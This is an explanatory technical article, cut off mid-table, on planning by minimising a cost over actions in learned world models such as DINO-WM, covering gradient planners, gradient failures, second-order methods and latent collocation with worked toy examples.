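# Planning by minimising a cost over actions in learned world models: gradient descent, search and model error

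## What does it mean to plan by minimising a cost over actions?

Planning with a learned world model is a method of choosing actions in robotics and artificial intelligence. Before acting, the agent predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, assigns the predicted outcome a cost, and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. The cost is a single number that is lower for better outcomes, such as the distance remaining between a robot's gripper and the object it should grasp. The predictions come from the world model, a function (today usually a neural network) trained on recorded experience to predict the next state from the current state and an action.

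Control engineers have planned in much this way since the 1980s, first in chemical plants and oil refineries, mostly with linear models fitted to measurements of the plant. Machine learning has since produced models that learn from camera images and can model things that are hard to describe with equations, such as a rope on a table. These models have errors, and a search for the lowest predicted cost can find an action sequence that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Much of the research on these planners deals with this problem or with how to search a large space of actions quickly.

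### The planning problem

The agent starts from an observation $o_0$, normally an image. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the image into a latent state $z_0$, a vector that stands in for the scene in all later calculations. The world model $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, takes a latent state and an action and returns a prediction of the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in with the next action gives a rollout, a chain of predicted states $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H$ for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$. The number of steps $H$ is the horizon. The goal is usually an image as well, and the encoder turns it into a vector $z_g$. Apart from the numbering of the steps, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, write the planning problem as

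$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \; \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2 \quad \text{where} \quad \hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \quad \hat z_t = f_\theta(\hat z_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The quantity to the right of "min" is the predicted cost, which is the only cost available to the planner. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) obtain the true cost by executing the actions in the simulator and computing the same distance using the final image.

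A case small enough for pencil and paper shows what the minimum looks like. Let the state be a position $s$ on a line and the action a push $u$, and let the model be $s' = s + u$. The start is 0, the goal is 3, the horizon is two steps, and the cost is

$$(s_2 - 3)^2 + 0.1\,(u_0^2 + u_1^2).$$

The first part penalises distance from the goal and the second penalises effort. The two pushes enter the cost in the same way, so they are equal at the optimum. If each push is $u$, the cost is $(2u-3)^2 + 0.2u^2$. Its derivative, $4(2u-3) + 0.4u$, is zero at $u = 12/8.4 \approx 1.43$, so the plan is to push by 1.43 twice. The model predicts a final position of 2.86, slightly short of the goal, because closing the remaining gap would increase the effort penalty more than it would reduce the distance penalty. The predicted cost is 0.43.

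Algebra is enough here because the model is linear and the cost is quadratic. When the model is a neural network, there is no formula for the best actions and the cost can have many local minima as a function of the actions, so the planner has to search.

The cost itself leaves the designer a good deal of freedom. A cost on the final state alone gives no credit for getting close early, so some planners add a running cost, a term for each step along the way:

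$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \,\|\hat z_t - z_g\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{H} \|a_t\|^2.$$

The second sum is the same kind of action penalty as in the toy case, and many planners leave it out. Agrawal and colleagues use only the first sum, with weights that double at each step on two navigation tasks and halve at each step on a pushing task. They chose these weights by trial, and report that the weighted version performed at least as well as the plain one. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) uses weights of the same kind and adds a term for the robot's own sensed position. Other planners measure distance differently. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot control model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), adds up absolute differences between predicted and goal features instead of squared ones, and the paper calls the result an energy. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also calls its cost an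 energy. It adds to the latent distance a second term that is large when a decoder's description of the predicted final state disagrees with the description of the goal. A cost can also include safeguards, such as a penalty for collisions.

Throughout the search the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Training and planning are both minimisations, often by related methods, but over different variables. In training, the actions come from recorded data and the weights change until the predicted next state matches the encoded next image:

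$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(\mathrm{enc}(o_t), a_{t+1}) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})\|^2.$$

During planning, the agent keeps the model's weights fixed and optimises only the actions. If the model is wrong about an action, the same error therefore recurs in every round of the search and in later episodes, until someone retrains the model.

### Planning compared with a learned policy

The common alternative to planning is a policy, a network that maps an observation straight to an action. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy must contain the solutions to all its tasks by the end of training. A planner instead finds a solution when it is given a task. Its model learns only how the world responds to actions, and the task is specified afterwards as a goal image. One trained model can therefore be used for any goal that an image can show, provided the training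 data cover the states and actions on the way there.

Minimising a cost over actions takes more computation at the moment of decision than running a policy, which needs only one pass through a network. Zhou and colleagues report that a single plan took 53 seconds on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, with ten rounds of search and 100 candidate sequences in each. That is far too slow for a robot that must react to a falling cup. Many systems combine the two approaches by having a learned policy propose the actions from which the search starts, an arrangement known as a policy prior.

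### DINO-WM, a concrete system

Later researchers have tested many planners on DINO-WM, the world model that Zhou and colleagues introduced. Its encoder is a frozen copy of DINOv2, a vision network that learned general-purpose features from a large collection of images. DINOv2 divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers, so a latent state has about 75,000 entries. Training changes only the predictor, a transformer with roughly 19 million parameters. It takes the latest one or three latent states, depending on the task, with the actions attached to every patch, and outputs the features of the next image.

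The predictor outputs features and never has to produce pixels. A separate decoder can turn those features into pictures for people to look at, but planning does not use it. When the decoder's error was allowed to influence the predictor's training, success on a pushing task fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The training data are recorded trajectories of images and actions, without rewards.

Neighbouring video frames look almost alike, so a model could predict the next one well by copying the current one. In most of its tasks, DINO-WM therefore predicts the result of five actions in a single step and makes no prediction for the moments in between. Planners on DINO-WM commonly look five steps ahead, or 25 actions. If each action is a two-dimensional force on a ball, a plan is a list of 50 numbers, and the planner looks for the list whose predicted final features are closest to those of the goal image.

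A planner of this kind depends on both the encoder and the predictor. Zhou and colleagues replaced the patch features with a single vector summarising the whole image. In a task where the agent must find a door in a wall, success fell from 0.96 to 0.58 with DINOv2's own summary vector and to 0.12 with one from a standard image classifier. They attribute the drop to the loss of spatial detail in a single vector. If so, the predictor has less information to work with and the distance to the goal no longer reflects where things are, but the experiment does not separate these two effects. The amount of training data mattered as much. On the pushing task, a model trained on 200 trajectories had a success rate of 0.08, compared with 0.92 for one trained on 18,500.

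### The test tasks

The same six simulated tasks recur in this literature. Two of them, Cube and TwoRoom, appear mainly in experiments on LeWorldModel (LeWM), a newer world model that learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels.

| Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation, and bring the pusher to its own target |
| Wall | Move a point from one room to another through a door in the wall between them |
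| PointMaze | Steer a ball with momentum through a maze by applying forces |
| Reacher | Bring a two-joint arm into a given pose, the whole arm and not only its tip |
| Cube | Move a cube to its target with a robot arm |
| TwoRoom | Reach a goal in a two-room layout by going through a door, as in Wall |

These problems are short. In Agrawal and colleagues' versions of PushT, PointMaze and Wall, for example, the goal is 25 actions from the start. Conditions can also differ between papers for tasks with the same name. Zhou and colleagues trained their Reacher model on 3,000 trajectories of 100 steps, while Agrawal and colleagues used 10,000 trajectories of 200 steps from an expert policy. Both groups tested DINO-WM with replanning and the same type of planner, but Zhou and colleagues report success rates of 0.92 on Reacher and 0.96 on Wall, while Agrawal and colleagues report 0.66 and 0.82.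 Comparisons between planners are therefore safest within a single paper. Both groups also tested on about 50 problems per task, so one more or one fewer success changes the rate by about two percentage points.

### Executing the whole plan, or planning again

An agent can carry out all $H$ actions in a plan without taking new observations, which makes the plan open-loop. Or it can execute only the first action or first few, take a new observation, and solve the planning problem again from there. Engineers call this second procedure model predictive control (MPC), or receding-horizon control because the end of the planning window moves forward with the agent. A shorter name for it is replanning.

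Suppose the real system in the toy problem moves by $2u$ where the model predicts $u$. The open-loop plan pushes by 1.43 twice, and the system ends at 5.71, almost as far beyond the goal as the start was short of it. The true cost is 7.8, against a predicted 0.43. With replanning, the first push takes the system to 2.86, where the model had predicted 1.43. The agent observes this position and makes a new two-step plan for the remaining distance of 0.14. The first push of that plan is 0.07, which takes the system to 2.99. The model is still wrong by a factor of two, but each new plan starts from the observed position, so errors from earlier predictions don't accumulate.

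Replanning works here because the model gets the direction of the movement right and only the size wrong. If the real system moved by $-u$, the first push would take it to −1.43. The system would then be further from the goal, so the planner would choose a harder push of 2.11 and drive it to −3.54, which is worse than the −2.86 of the open-loop plan. Replanning corrects errors that a new observation can reveal and the next plan can undo. It doesn't help when the model is wrong in the same harmful way at every step, and it comes too late when a single action does the damage, such as a robot pushing a block off the table.

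Replanning also has a small drawback. With a perfectly accurate model, the replanning agent in the toy problem reaches 2.18 after two pushes, while the open-loop plan reaches 2.86. Each new plan gives the agent two more steps to finish, so it spreads the effort over them.

Replanning helps DINO-WM much more on some tasks than on others. Zhou and colleagues compared open-loop execution with replanning, using CEM, a planner that repeatedly samples action sequences and concentrates on the best ones. With replanning, success rose from 0.74 to 0.96 on Wall and from 0.80 to 0.98 on PointMaze, but only from 0.86 to 0.90 on PushT, a difference of two problems out of 50.

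Studies differ in how often the agent replans. V-JEPA 2-AC replans after every robot action. Agrawal and colleagues execute one block of five actions at a time and allow ten plans per episode. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* gives DINO-WM up to 30 plans, each starting its search from the previous one. Its LeWM agent executes all five blocks before replanning, so it can plan only twice if its budget of 50 steps counts single actions. An agent with 30 attempts can recover from several bad plans and still count as successful, so Tian and colleagues also test the agent when it executes the result of a single search to the end.

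### Where the idea comes from

Planning by minimising a cost over actions comes from optimal control, the theory of steering a system over time so that the total cost is as small as possible. Solving that problem over the whole future is too hard for most practical systems. Model predictive control (MPC) instead solves it over a short window, applies the first action and starts again. MPC has succeeded in industry largely because it tolerates moderate errors in the model.

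Thrun, Möller and Linden's *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990) was an early use of neural networks for this kind of planning. They trained a network to predict the next state and the reward, which they called the reinforcement. They then chained copies of the network to look several steps ahead and improved the actions by gradient descent through the chain. The quantity they minimised, which they called an energy, measured how far the predicted reward fell short of the desired one. Their agent performed the first action of the plan, then repeated the whole procedure.

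The paper's main demonstration was a simulated robot arm that had to approach a rolling ball. An arm that reduces its distance to the ball at every moment ends up trailing behind it. Looking four steps ahead, with later steps weighted more heavily, the arm took a short cut to where the ball was going. When the energy was changed so that the arm had to come at the ball from above, it did so without retraining, though planning took twice as many rounds of optimisation. Being able to change the goal without retraining is the advantage over a policy, and the paper showed it in 1990 on a small problem. The paper also has an early policy prior, an "experience network" that learned to propose the first version of each plan. It describes two limits that remain today: planning over a finite horizon ignores whatever happens after it, and gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

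At the same conference Sutton presented Dyna, an architecture in which the agent alternates between acting in the world and practising on a learned model of it. Dyna combines planning with trial-and-error learning, whereas Thrun and colleagues optimised a new plan each time the agent had to choose an action.

Much of the recent work on latent world models takes its vocabulary from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In a position paper on autonomous machine intelligence, LeCun (2022) asked how machines can reason and plan in ways compatible with gradient-based learning. The agent he proposed has a perception module, a world model, a cost module and an actor that proposes actions. In a colloquium talk the same year, LeCun (2022) distinguished two modes. In Mode 1, a policy computes an action directly from the perceived state. In Mode 2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the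 world model predicts the outcome, and the actor adjusts the sequence to lower the cost. Meta AI quotes him as saying that the actor then outputs the first action of the best sequence "in a fashion similar to classical optimal control".

The proposal treats planning as energy minimisation. An energy is a function that assigns low numbers to combinations of values that fit together and high numbers to those that do not. Inference means holding the known values fixed and adjusting the unknown ones until the energy is low. In planning, the current state and the cost function are known, and the actions are unknown. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent knows its cost function and can compute derivatives through every module, so it can work out an action's cost without acting in the world.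 Part of the cost is hard-wired. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs, which offers a way around the finite horizon that Thrun and colleagues had listed as a limit.

LeCun's formulation leaves open how to find the minimum. The talk lists gradient descent and dynamic programming among the options. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, an essay on the proposal, describes the choice as depending on the task. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the cost has a derivative with respect to each action, and gradient-based optimisation can use these derivatives to lower the cost. When actions are discrete moves, as in a board game, there are no such derivatives, but the actor can use tree search, which extends promising sequences one move at a time.

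## How does a gradient planner work, and where do its gradients fail?

The world model consists of differentiable operations, so the software that computes how the training error depends on each weight can also compute how the predicted cost depends on each action. A gradient planner uses these derivatives to shift every action slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. The full procedure is short:

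1. Choose a first guess for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$, often random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Apply the model $H$ times, starting from the current latent state, to obtain the rollout.
3. Compute the predicted cost $C$ from the rollout.
4. Work backwards through the rollout to find the derivative of $C$ with respect to each action. This is backpropagation, the method that also trains neural networks.
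5. Replace each $a_t$ by $a_t - \eta\,\partial C/\partial a_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Agrawal and colleagues run 100 rounds for each plan.

In the two-push problem from the previous section (start 0, goal 3, a small penalty on effort), the derivative of the cost with respect to each push $u$ is $2(s_2 - 3) + 0.2u$. If both pushes start at 0, the derivative is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the pushes rise to 0.6, then 0.95, then 1.15, and after ten rounds they reach 1.42, close to the optimum of 1.43. With a step size of 0.5, the first round takes them to 3, past the optimum, and each later round misses by 10 percent more than the one before. The largest usable step depends on how sharply the cost curves, which in a long rollout depends on how small changes propagate through the model.

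### From the final cost back to the first action

The first action affects the final state only through the states in between. By the chain rule, the derivative of a cost on the final state is therefore a product:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_1} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \hat z_H}\;\frac{\partial \hat z_H}{\partial \hat z_{H-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial \hat z_2}{\partial \hat z_1}\;\frac{\partial \hat z_1}{\partial a_1}.$$

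For the squared distance to the goal, the first factor is $2(\hat z_H - z_g)^\top$. The middle factors are the model's Jacobians, matrices that hold the derivative of every entry of the next state with respect to every entry of the current one. There are $H-1$ of them for the first action and none for the last. Backpropagation multiplies from the left, so it carries one row of numbers back through the rollout and never builds the matrices. It needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so memory use grows linearly with the horizon. Storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest makes memory use grow with the square root of the horizon instead, as Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Gradients are Not All You Need*.

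When the state is one-dimensional, each Jacobian is a single number. Let the model be $s' = \lambda s + u$ and the horizon 25 steps. The effect of the first action is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each of the 24 later steps, so the derivative of the final state with respect to that action is $\lambda^{24}$. The derivative with respect to the last action is 1 for any $\lambda$. The cost used in the table is the squared distance to the goal plus 0.1 times the sum of squared actions.

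| λ | Derivative of the final state with respect to the first action | Largest stable step size | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0047 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.04 | 251 |
| 1.2 | 79.5 | 0.000048 | about 207,000 |

The condition number is the ratio of the cost's largest curvature to its smallest, and the number of rounds plain gradient descent needs grows roughly in proportion to it. For $\lambda = 1.2$, the steep direction moves the final state, while the shallow directions shift effort between actions without changing the final state. With the right step size, the planner therefore reaches the goal within a few rounds, but it would need on the order of 100,000 more to remove the wasted effort in a random first guess. If the step size is slightly too large, the plan diverges.

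For $\lambda = 0.8$, the planner hardly changes the first action. That is correct in this linear problem, because an early push has almost died away by step 25. But hardly changing the first action is a handicap when an early action matters only if it is large enough. For example, turning a door handle a little further may barely change the predicted final state until the door opens.

In a model with many state variables, the eigenvalues of the Jacobians replace $\lambda$. Metz and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the product of Jacobians stays bounded when all eigenvalues are smaller than one in magnitude, and can grow exponentially when some are larger. A single rollout can magnify changes in some directions and shrink them towards zero in others.

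Each DINO-WM step covers five actions, so the gradient through a 25-action plan passes through only four state Jacobians. This reduces how often the network's own irregularities can multiply, but deviations that grow in the real system still grow in the model. If each action magnifies deviations by a factor of 1.2, an accurate five-action model must magnify them by about 2.5 per step.

### When the direction becomes random

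A large gradient would only be a matter of step size if it still pointed towards better plans. A one-variable function that Metz and colleagues use shows how it can fail to do so:

$$\ell(x) = 0.1\,\sin(xw/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1.$$

This is a wide bowl with a ripple on it. The ripple never changes the cost by more than 0.1 in either direction, but with $w = 100$ its slope reaches 3.2, while the slope of the bowl at $x = 5$ is only 0.1. The derivative there comes almost entirely from the ripple, so following the derivative downhill leads to the nearest small dip.

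Long rollouts can produce such ripples. Metz and colleagues simulated Ant, a four-legged walking robot, and plotted the loss as they varied its policy's weights along a line. The curve was smooth for short rollouts and became jagged as they added steps. Averaging the loss over several random runs made the curve smooth again, but the variance of the individual gradients grew exponentially with rollout length.

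The same thing happens in learned models. In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) trained a probabilistic model of a cart that has to swing a pendulum upright, and optimised a policy by backpropagating through simulated runs of three seconds, or 30 steps. For some policy settings the gradients were accurate. For settings a short distance away, their variance was about 400,000 times larger, and the researchers estimated that averaging it out would take some 400 million simulated trajectories. They concluded that this variance, which turns optimisation into a random walk, was the main cause of an earlier failure of the method, which its author had blamed on local minima. Gradient estimates that used only the predicted costs of the trajectories, without differentiating through the simulated steps, were accurate with a few hundred trajectories.

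Thirty steps is close to the length of the plans in this literature, but these experiments optimised policies, and a policy changes the chain. It reacts to the state, so each Jacobian contains an extra term:

$$\frac{d s_{t+1}}{d s_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

With a fixed sequence of actions, only the first term remains. When Metz and colleagues multiplied the initial weights of Ant's policy by 0.01, the largest eigenvalues fell to about one and the gradients stopped exploding. An oversensitive policy may therefore have caused much of the explosion, although the smaller weights also make the robot barely move its legs, which makes its dynamics gentler. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports the same growth in variance with the horizon for a double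 pendulum with no policy and the starting position as the only variable. None of these experiments measured how often this happens with a learned model and a plan of 25 fixed actions.

### Walls, flat regions and contact

With some costs, a gradient planner gets stuck on a poor plan even when every derivative is exact and moderate in size. Suppose an agent stands at (0, 0), its goal is at (4, 0), and a wall runs along $x = 2$ with a door at (2, 3). The cost is the squared distance from the end of the plan to the goal. A plan that heads straight for the goal ends against the wall at (2, 0), where the cost is 4. Ending half a unit further along the wall raises the cost to 4.25, and ending at the door raises it to 13. A plan that goes through the door can bring the cost to zero, but changing the first plan into it by small steps means going through much worse plans, so gradient descent stays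 at the wall. Replanning from the wall doesn't help unless the horizon is long enough to get through the door and the new search starts from a different first guess.

In other places the cost is flat. If a robot's hand passes above a block without touching it, small changes to the hand's movement still don't move the block. The derivative of the block's final position with respect to the actions is then zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate that the planner should lower the hand.

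Contact also makes outcomes jump. A ball thrown at a wall either clears the top or bounces back, and a tiny change in the throw can decide which. Suh and colleagues studied what such jumps do to gradients. They added random noise to the actions, which rounds off the jumps in the average cost, and compared two ways of estimating the slope of that average:

$$\hat g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \nabla C(a + \sigma\epsilon_i), \qquad \hat g_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{C(a+\sigma\epsilon_i) - C(a)}{\sigma}\,\epsilon_i.$$

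Here $\epsilon_i$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The first-order estimate $\hat g_1$ averages derivatives. The zeroth-order estimate $\hat g_0$ uses only costs, and gives more weight to noise samples that change the cost more.

Let the cost be 1 if a push is too weak to free a stuck block and 0 if it is strong enough. The derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold, so $\hat g_1$ is zero for any number of samples. Its variance is also zero, so the wrong answer looks reliable. $\hat g_0$ gives the right slope on average because some of its noisy pushes cross the threshold.

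Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes $\hat g_1$ correct on average, but with few samples the error remains. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias and illustrate it with a derivative that is $1/\beta$ with probability $\beta$ and zero otherwise, so its mean is 1. If $\beta$ is 0.001, a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about 90 percent of the time. This matters for learned models because a neural network that has learned a contact accurately usually has a steep ramp in place of the jump.

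Two of their tests optimised a sequence of actions, as a planner does. In the first, the optimiser chose 200 forces to apply to one block so that it pushed a second block to a target, with the contact modelled as a spring. First-order gradients did better than zeroth-order gradients when the spring was soft, but worse when it was 100 times stiffer. In the second, one object had to drag another along by friction. First-order gradients improved the plan faster at first, but then took it past the point where the objects slip, and performance collapsed.

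Suh and colleagues proposed mixing the two estimates and relying more on $\hat g_0$ where they disagree strongly. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) and confirmed that first-order gradients fail in the friction task and in others built around a jump. They found that the stiff spring caused variance, not bias, and that the mixing rule was hard to use because its threshold had to range from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks.

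Their replacement compares how much costs and derivatives vary within a batch. Where the cost is smooth, derivatives vary when costs vary widely. If the costs vary widely but the derivatives hardly vary, there is probably a jump nearby, and the method uses $\hat g_0$ alone. One setting worked for all the tasks built around jumps.

This check seemed unnecessary on standard simulated robots. Onoda and colleagues made the ground contacts of Ant 10 times stiffer than usual, and those of Hopper, a one-legged robot, 50 times stiffer. First-order gradients alone did poorly on both. Inverse-variance weighting, which Parmas had introduced in *PIPPS*, gave the best results when applied to the two estimates at each time step, without any test for jumps. On a cart with a pole, which involves no contact, first-order gradients did as well as any mixture. These policies were trained in simulators with exact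 physics, but the results suggest that plain noise is more typical of robot control than the failures in constructed examples with a single jump.

A basic gradient planner cannot use either remedy, because it follows a single rollout without noise and so has no variance to measure. Adding a batch of perturbed rollouts would provide a variance, but it would also use some of the computation that gradients are supposed to save.

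### Derivatives that training never checked

Simulators at least have the right derivatives for the physics they contain. A learned model may not, because training on the next state compares predicted values and never compares slopes. Suppose a push of $u$ really moves an object by $u$, and a network predicts

$$u + 0.01\,\sin(1000u).$$

The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, so the training loss is close to zero. The derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000u)$, which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign for nearly half of all pushes. A real network is unlikely to have such a regular ripple, but recorded data seldom include several different actions from exactly the same state, so they provide little information about how the outcome changes with the action.

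Agrawal and colleagues suggest this as one reason why gradient planning has done poorly with world models. As evidence, they plotted DINO-WM's predicted cost on PushT over a grid of action sequences and found a rough surface with many local minima. Fine-tuning the model on perturbed inputs made the surface smoother, while fine-tuning on trajectories from the planner made almost no difference. The plot is a two-dimensional slice of a much higher-dimensional space, and the researchers chose its axes to run through solutions the planner had found. The plot fits their explanation, but it can't show how much of the roughness comes from errors in the model's gradients and how much from the task, since contact with the block can make the true cost rough too.

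### The usual aids

A common precaution is to start from several initial guesses. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) describes Grad-MPC, a planner that draws random action sequences, improves each by gradient steps, and executes the first action of the best one. In the wall example, one guess may happen to lead through the door. This becomes less likely as plans get longer, because more actions have to be roughly right at once. The paper identifies local minima as the method's main weakness and reports that a trained policy overtakes Grad-MPC given enough data.

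A policy can also supply the first guess. On two tasks where rewards are rare, gradient steps from a policy's proposal raised the average score from 609 to 726 for catching a ball in a cup and from 640 to 701 for swinging up a pole. The first gain is much smaller than the standard deviations of the results, which were 337 and 237. The second gain is small, but larger relative to the spread of its results.

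Many planners use Adam, an optimiser that divides each variable's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. In the scalar example with $\lambda = 1.2$, the first action's gradient is 79.5 times as large as the last's, but Adam changes both actions by about the same amount. The final state remains just as sensitive to the actions. With a step size of 0.2, which Agrawal and colleagues use on their own tasks, a first step that moves all 25 actions the same way shifts the final state by 94 when $\lambda = 1.2$ and by 1 when $\lambda = 0.8$.

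Adding a cost on intermediate states lets early actions affect the total cost through fewer model steps. In the scalar example, the first action changes the first predicted state with a derivative of 1, so its gradient no longer vanishes when $\lambda$ is below one. When $\lambda$ is above one, the long products remain in the sum and dominate it. Penalising intermediate states can also make detours harder to find, because every step spent away from the goal adds to the cost. The weights Agrawal and colleagues use for Wall and PointMaze limit this penalty by doubling at each step, so over five model steps the final state carries just over half the total weight.

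Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length without changing its direction. In the scalar example with $\lambda = 1.2$, clipping prevents the plan from diverging, but the plan still jumps back and forth across the optimum if the step size is too large. Parmas and colleagues point out that when the gradient's direction is random, clipping only makes the random steps shorter. Metz and colleagues tried a range of clipping strengths and step sizes on Ant and found no combination that worked.

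Truncation, which stops the backward pass after a set number of steps, worked better. Backpropagating through all 400 steps of an Ant run never produced a useful policy, even after an extensive search over settings. Cutting the chain at regular intervals did produce one, but only for a narrow range of interval lengths. With shorter intervals, the robot mostly learned to lunge forward and stay on its feet, and longer ones failed altogether. Truncation would do little for a planner with a cost on the final state alone, since actions before the cut would receive no gradient. Another approach optimises the intermediate states as well as the actions, so that each derivative spans only one model step.

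### Using curvature: differential dynamic programming and iLQR

The step-size problem is milder for methods that use the curvature of the cost. Differential dynamic programming (DDP), which David Mayne introduced in 1966, starts from a rollout of the current plan and approximates the model and the cost around it by quadratic functions. It then works backwards from the last step, computing for each action a fixed change and a correction for any deviation of the state from the rollout. A forward pass applies these changes to produce a new rollout, and the procedure repeats. The iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR) is a version of DDP that leaves out the second derivatives of the model to save computation. On the scalar problem, where the model is linear and the cost quadratic, either method finds the exact optimum in one pass, even for $\lambda = 1.2$. On nonlinear problems, both usually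 need safeguards against steps that go beyond the region where the approximation is accurate.

Second-order methods need a lot of memory and computation when the learned model is large. Their backward pass needs the full Jacobians, which ordinary backpropagation avoids building. With DINO-WM's latent states of about 75,000 numbers, a single Jacobian has more than five billion entries and takes up over 20 gigabytes at standard precision. The matrix that describes how the remaining cost curves with the state is just as large. Models with a few dozen state variables don't have this problem. A second-order step also relies more heavily on the model's derivatives than a gradient step does, so errors in them can move the plan a long way in the wrong direction in a single step.

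## Does it help to optimise the intermediate states as well?

The gradient planners described so far vary only the actions and obtain the states from a rollout, an approach that control engineers call shooting. The alternative is to treat the intermediate states as unknowns too. The planner guesses a state for every step along with the actions, then adjusts both until the model's prediction from each guessed state matches the next one:

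$$\min_{s_1,\dots,s_{H-1},\;a_1,\dots,a_H}\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\|f_\theta(s_{t-1},a_t)-s_t\|^2,\qquad s_0=z_0,\quad s_H=z_g.$$

The last state equals the goal by definition, so the sum contains only mismatches and no term for distance to the goal. It is zero exactly when the guessed states form a rollout that ends at the goal.

In the two-push problem without the effort penalty (start 0, goal 3, model $s' = s + u$), suppose the first guess is 1.5 for the middle state and 0 for both pushes. Each step then has a mismatch of 1.5. The derivative of the sum of squared mismatches with respect to each push is −3, and computing it requires only that push's step. Raising both pushes to 1.5 brings the sum to zero.

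If the goal is out of reach, changing the guessed states can lower the loss without bringing the agent any closer to the goal. Suppose no push can exceed 1, so the best rollout ends at 2 with a loss of 1. Moving the middle state to 1.5 splits the remaining gap between the two steps and lowers the loss to 0.5, but the pushes still take the agent only to 2.

### Parallel model calls and shorter derivatives

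In a rollout, the model can't predict the third state before it has predicted the second. When the planner guesses the states instead, it has every input from the start and can send all $H$ state-action pairs through the network as one batch. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but a graphics card usually processes one batch much faster than $H$ calls in a row.

The derivative with respect to the first action now involves only the first mismatch, so the long product of Jacobians disappears. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, worked out what this does to the curvature of the loss when the model is linear, $s' = As + Ba$. With shooting, the largest curvature is at least $2\mu^2|\lambda|^{2(H-1)}$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ larger than one in magnitude and $\mu$ is the strength with which the actions drive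 that direction. It therefore grows exponentially with the horizon. With free states, the largest curvature is at most

$$6\,(1+\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$$

for any horizon, because each free state appears in only two terms of the sum.

In the scalar example from the previous section, with $\lambda = 1.2$ and 25 steps, the largest curvature is about 41,000 for shooting and at most 21 with free states. The largest stable step size rises from 0.000048 to at least 0.097, a factor of about 2,000.

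The number of rounds also depends on the smallest curvature, which this analysis doesn't cover. With $\lambda = 1$ and actions that each move the state by only a tenth of their value, shooting can reach a goal at 3 in a single gradient step of the right size. Suppose the planner that also optimises states starts with the free states evenly spaced between start and goal and all actions at zero. Every step then has the same mismatch, so the two gradient terms for each state cancel and only the actions change. At the largest stable step size, this planner needs about 900 rounds to shrink the mismatch to one percent of its initial value. Using a larger step size for the actions than for the states removes most of the delay, but adds another step size to choose.

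### From multiple shooting to LatCo

Control researchers were optimising intermediate states long before anyone learned a world model from images. In 1984 Bock and Plitt published an algorithm for multiple shooting, which cuts the horizon into segments, gives each segment its own free starting state, and requires each segment to end where the next one starts. Collocation, which engineers were using for trajectories by 1987, treats the whole sequence of states as unknown and imposes the dynamics as constraints. For a world model that advances in fixed steps, multiple shooting with one-step segments leads to the sum above, and recent papers use both names for it. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) uses the term *latent collocation*, meaning that the free states are latent states.

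Roboticists used collocation to plan the movements of simulated humanoids and tasks with many contacts, but mostly with known physics and short state vectors. Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, extended it to models learned from images. Their planner, LatCo, maximises the predicted reward of the latent states minus a price for each mismatch:

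$$\sum_t r(s_t)\;-\;\sum_t \nu_t\left(\|f_\theta(s_{t-1},a_t)-s_t\|^2-\epsilon\right).$$

The $\nu_t$ are Lagrange multipliers. LatCo raises a multiplier while the mismatch is above the small tolerance $\epsilon$ and lowers it when the mismatch is below. Early in the search, mismatches are penalised only lightly, so the states move to wherever the reward is high. As the multipliers grow, the states and actions have to become consistent with the model. In one task, a robot must push a thermos with a stick. In early plans the stick flies through the air with nothing holding it, and later plans include the grasp needed to move it.

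This order suits tasks that give a reward only at the end. A planner that varies only the actions gets no useful signal until some sequence happens to pick up the stick and reach the thermos. Rybkin and colleagues tested LatCo on seven such tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, with plans of 30 or 50 steps. They ran each plan in the simulator for 25 or 30 actions before replanning. They compared LatCo with planners including CEM, MPPI (which also samples action sequences) and gradient descent on the actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

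| Task | LatCo | CEM | MPPI | Gradient descent on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 91 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Button press | 55 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
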